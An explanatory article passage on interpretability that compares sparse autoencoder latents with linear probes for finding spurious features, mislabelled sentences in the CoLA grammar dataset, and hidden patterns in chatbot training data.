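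To test whether the SAE was necessary, the researchers ran the logistic regression over about 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large open collection of text, and listed the kinds of token with the highest average scores. Most of the top ten were punctuation containing a full stop, so anyone who saw the list would have known to check how the texts ended.

This method gives a linear probe something like a latent's top examples. A general corpus helps because the training texts alone may not show which property the probe detects. If every AI-written training text has a formal tone and ends with a full stop, either property could cause the high scores. In general text, the two properties often occur separately.

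### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

Inspecting latents can also expose wrong labels. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains 10,657 English sentences from linguistics publications. Its labels usually record whether the original author considered the sentence acceptable. In the SAE with 1 million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that seemed to be active on ungrammatical text. Its AUC on the CoLA labels was only 0.76, but when they read the sentences on which the latent and the labels disagreed, the labels often seemed wrong. For example, "He will can go" was labelled grammatical.

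They then asked three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B, to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and treated the majority verdict as correct. That verdict differed from the label for 25% of the sentences.

An earlier human check had found fewer disagreements with the labels. For *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), the paper that introduced CoLA, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman had five linguistics doctoral students judge 200 sentences. The students' majority judgment contradicted 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attributed one or two percentage points of this to errors in scanning the original publications and the rest to missing context or dialect differences, so not all of the 13% are mistakes.

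The gap between 13% and 25% is too large to be chance with samples of this size. If the students were always right and the two samples were similar, at most 13 of the panel's 25 percentage points could be real errors, and the panel would be wrong about nearly half of the labels it rejected.

The five sentences labeled "grammatical" that most activated the latent include "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" and another with the same construction. This word order is literary but normal, as in "she said she would win, and win she did". The panel judged both sentences ungrammatical, so the latent and the panel may both be responding partly to unusual wording.

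Kantamneni and colleagues next compared three classifiers trained on the original labels: the single latent, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and logistic regression on raw activations. All three had about the same overall accuracy against the panel's verdicts, as did the original labels. But on the sentences the panel considered mislabelled, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by the 128-latent probe, with logistic regression well behind.

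This looks like robustness to bad labels, but equal overall accuracy means that the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. If a is a classifier's accuracy on the 75% of sentences where the panel and the label agree, and b is its accuracy on the other 25%, then

overall accuracy = 0.75a + 0.25b

With the total fixed, every 3 points gained on the mislabelled sentences cost 1 point on the rest. The original labels have a = 100% and b = 0% by definition, which gives 75%. The other two rows in this table are invented, but they show how classifiers can reach the same total:

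| Classifier | Panel agrees with the label (750 sentences) | Panel rejects the label (250 sentences) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Single latent | 80% | 60% | 75% |

With only two classes, a classifier agrees with the panel on a mislabelled sentence exactly when it disagrees with the label. Classifiers that are bad at reproducing the labels therefore have an advantage on these sentences. Random guessing would agree with the panel on 50% of them, more than the logistic regression in the table. The three classifiers also ranked in the order this would predict. Logistic regression has 3,584 weights to fit the labels, including the wrong ones, while the single latent has one weight and a constant.

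The latent does better than random guessing, which would be right only half the time overall. It is impressive that one SAE latent, whose direction was learned without labels, agrees with the panel about as often as the published labels do. But a developer building a grammar checker gains no accuracy from it. The labelling errors here may also follow a pattern, unlike the randomly flipped labels in the earlier experiments, so the result may not carry over to ordinary careless labelling.

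Kantamneni and colleagues also found wrong labels without the latent, by listing the sentences labelled "grammatical" that logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical. The list included "Susan hopes herself to sleep" and "Rub the cloth on the baby torn", and one sentence that was also among the latent's top five. It contained no examples of the literary word order, so it was at least as good a guide to real errors as the latent. The method is more reliable when the probe scoring a sentence was not trained on that sentence, because a probe can memorise a wrong label and then predict it.

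### What latents still offer

**Ready-made descriptions.** With an open SAE, a researcher can look up a latent's description in seconds. To inspect a linear probe, someone has to run the language model over a corpus, score every token and work out what the top ones have in common. This work is modest, and part of it only has to be done once, because any later probe on the same layer can reuse the stored activations. For 2.8 million tokens of Gemma-2-9B, these take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about raw activations in plain language, without an SAE, which may further reduce the SAE's advantage.

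Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that a linear probe has a single direction, while an SAE probe separates its evidence into latents. Suppose a linear probe for AI-written text adds 4 to the score for a final full stop and 1 for a formal tone. Nearly all the tokens with the highest scores will be full stops, so the tone will be hard to notice. The user would have to correct the punctuation in the data, retrain the probe and look again, whereas a list of SAE latents can show both patterns at once. An SAE can only reveal patterns for which it has latents, so the data may have faults that the list doesn't show.

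The case for latents is strongest when there are no labels to train a probe on. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to search for pairs of unrelated concepts that often occur together. In one test, they added 10 texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the patterns. A language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

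They then examined 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, an open chatbot. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for hope in the responses, because answers to mathematics problems contained the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and sometimes added it to answers about programming too. The language-model baseline missed this correlation. For the related task of describing how datasets differ, language models cost two to eight times as much as the SAE.

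Jiang and colleagues compared SAEs with language models and ordinary text embeddings, but not with probes on raw activations. To train such a probe, someone would first have had to suspect the pattern and label it. Jiang and colleagues' results support the distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), which argues that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts even though they do poorly at detecting known ones.

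The SAE doesn't have to come from the model that a developer wants to monitor. Because the faults are in the data, Smith and colleagues suggest checking a dataset with an open model such as Gemma 2 and then training the probe on a larger model that has no SAE.

Cleaning the data with latents also helps probes that do not use them. Smith and colleagues presume that, without this cleaning, the linear probe that beat their SAE probes would have learned the same spurious patterns and generalised less well. *False Sense of Security* trained probes without such cleaning, on Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two other datasets, and they recognised at most 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and a similar benchmark. The paper used a different layer and measured accuracy at a fixed threshold instead of AUC, so cleaning cannot explain the whole difference from DeepMind's AUC of 0.999. But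 cleaning with the SAE probably accounts for some of the linear probe's success in the DeepMind comparison.
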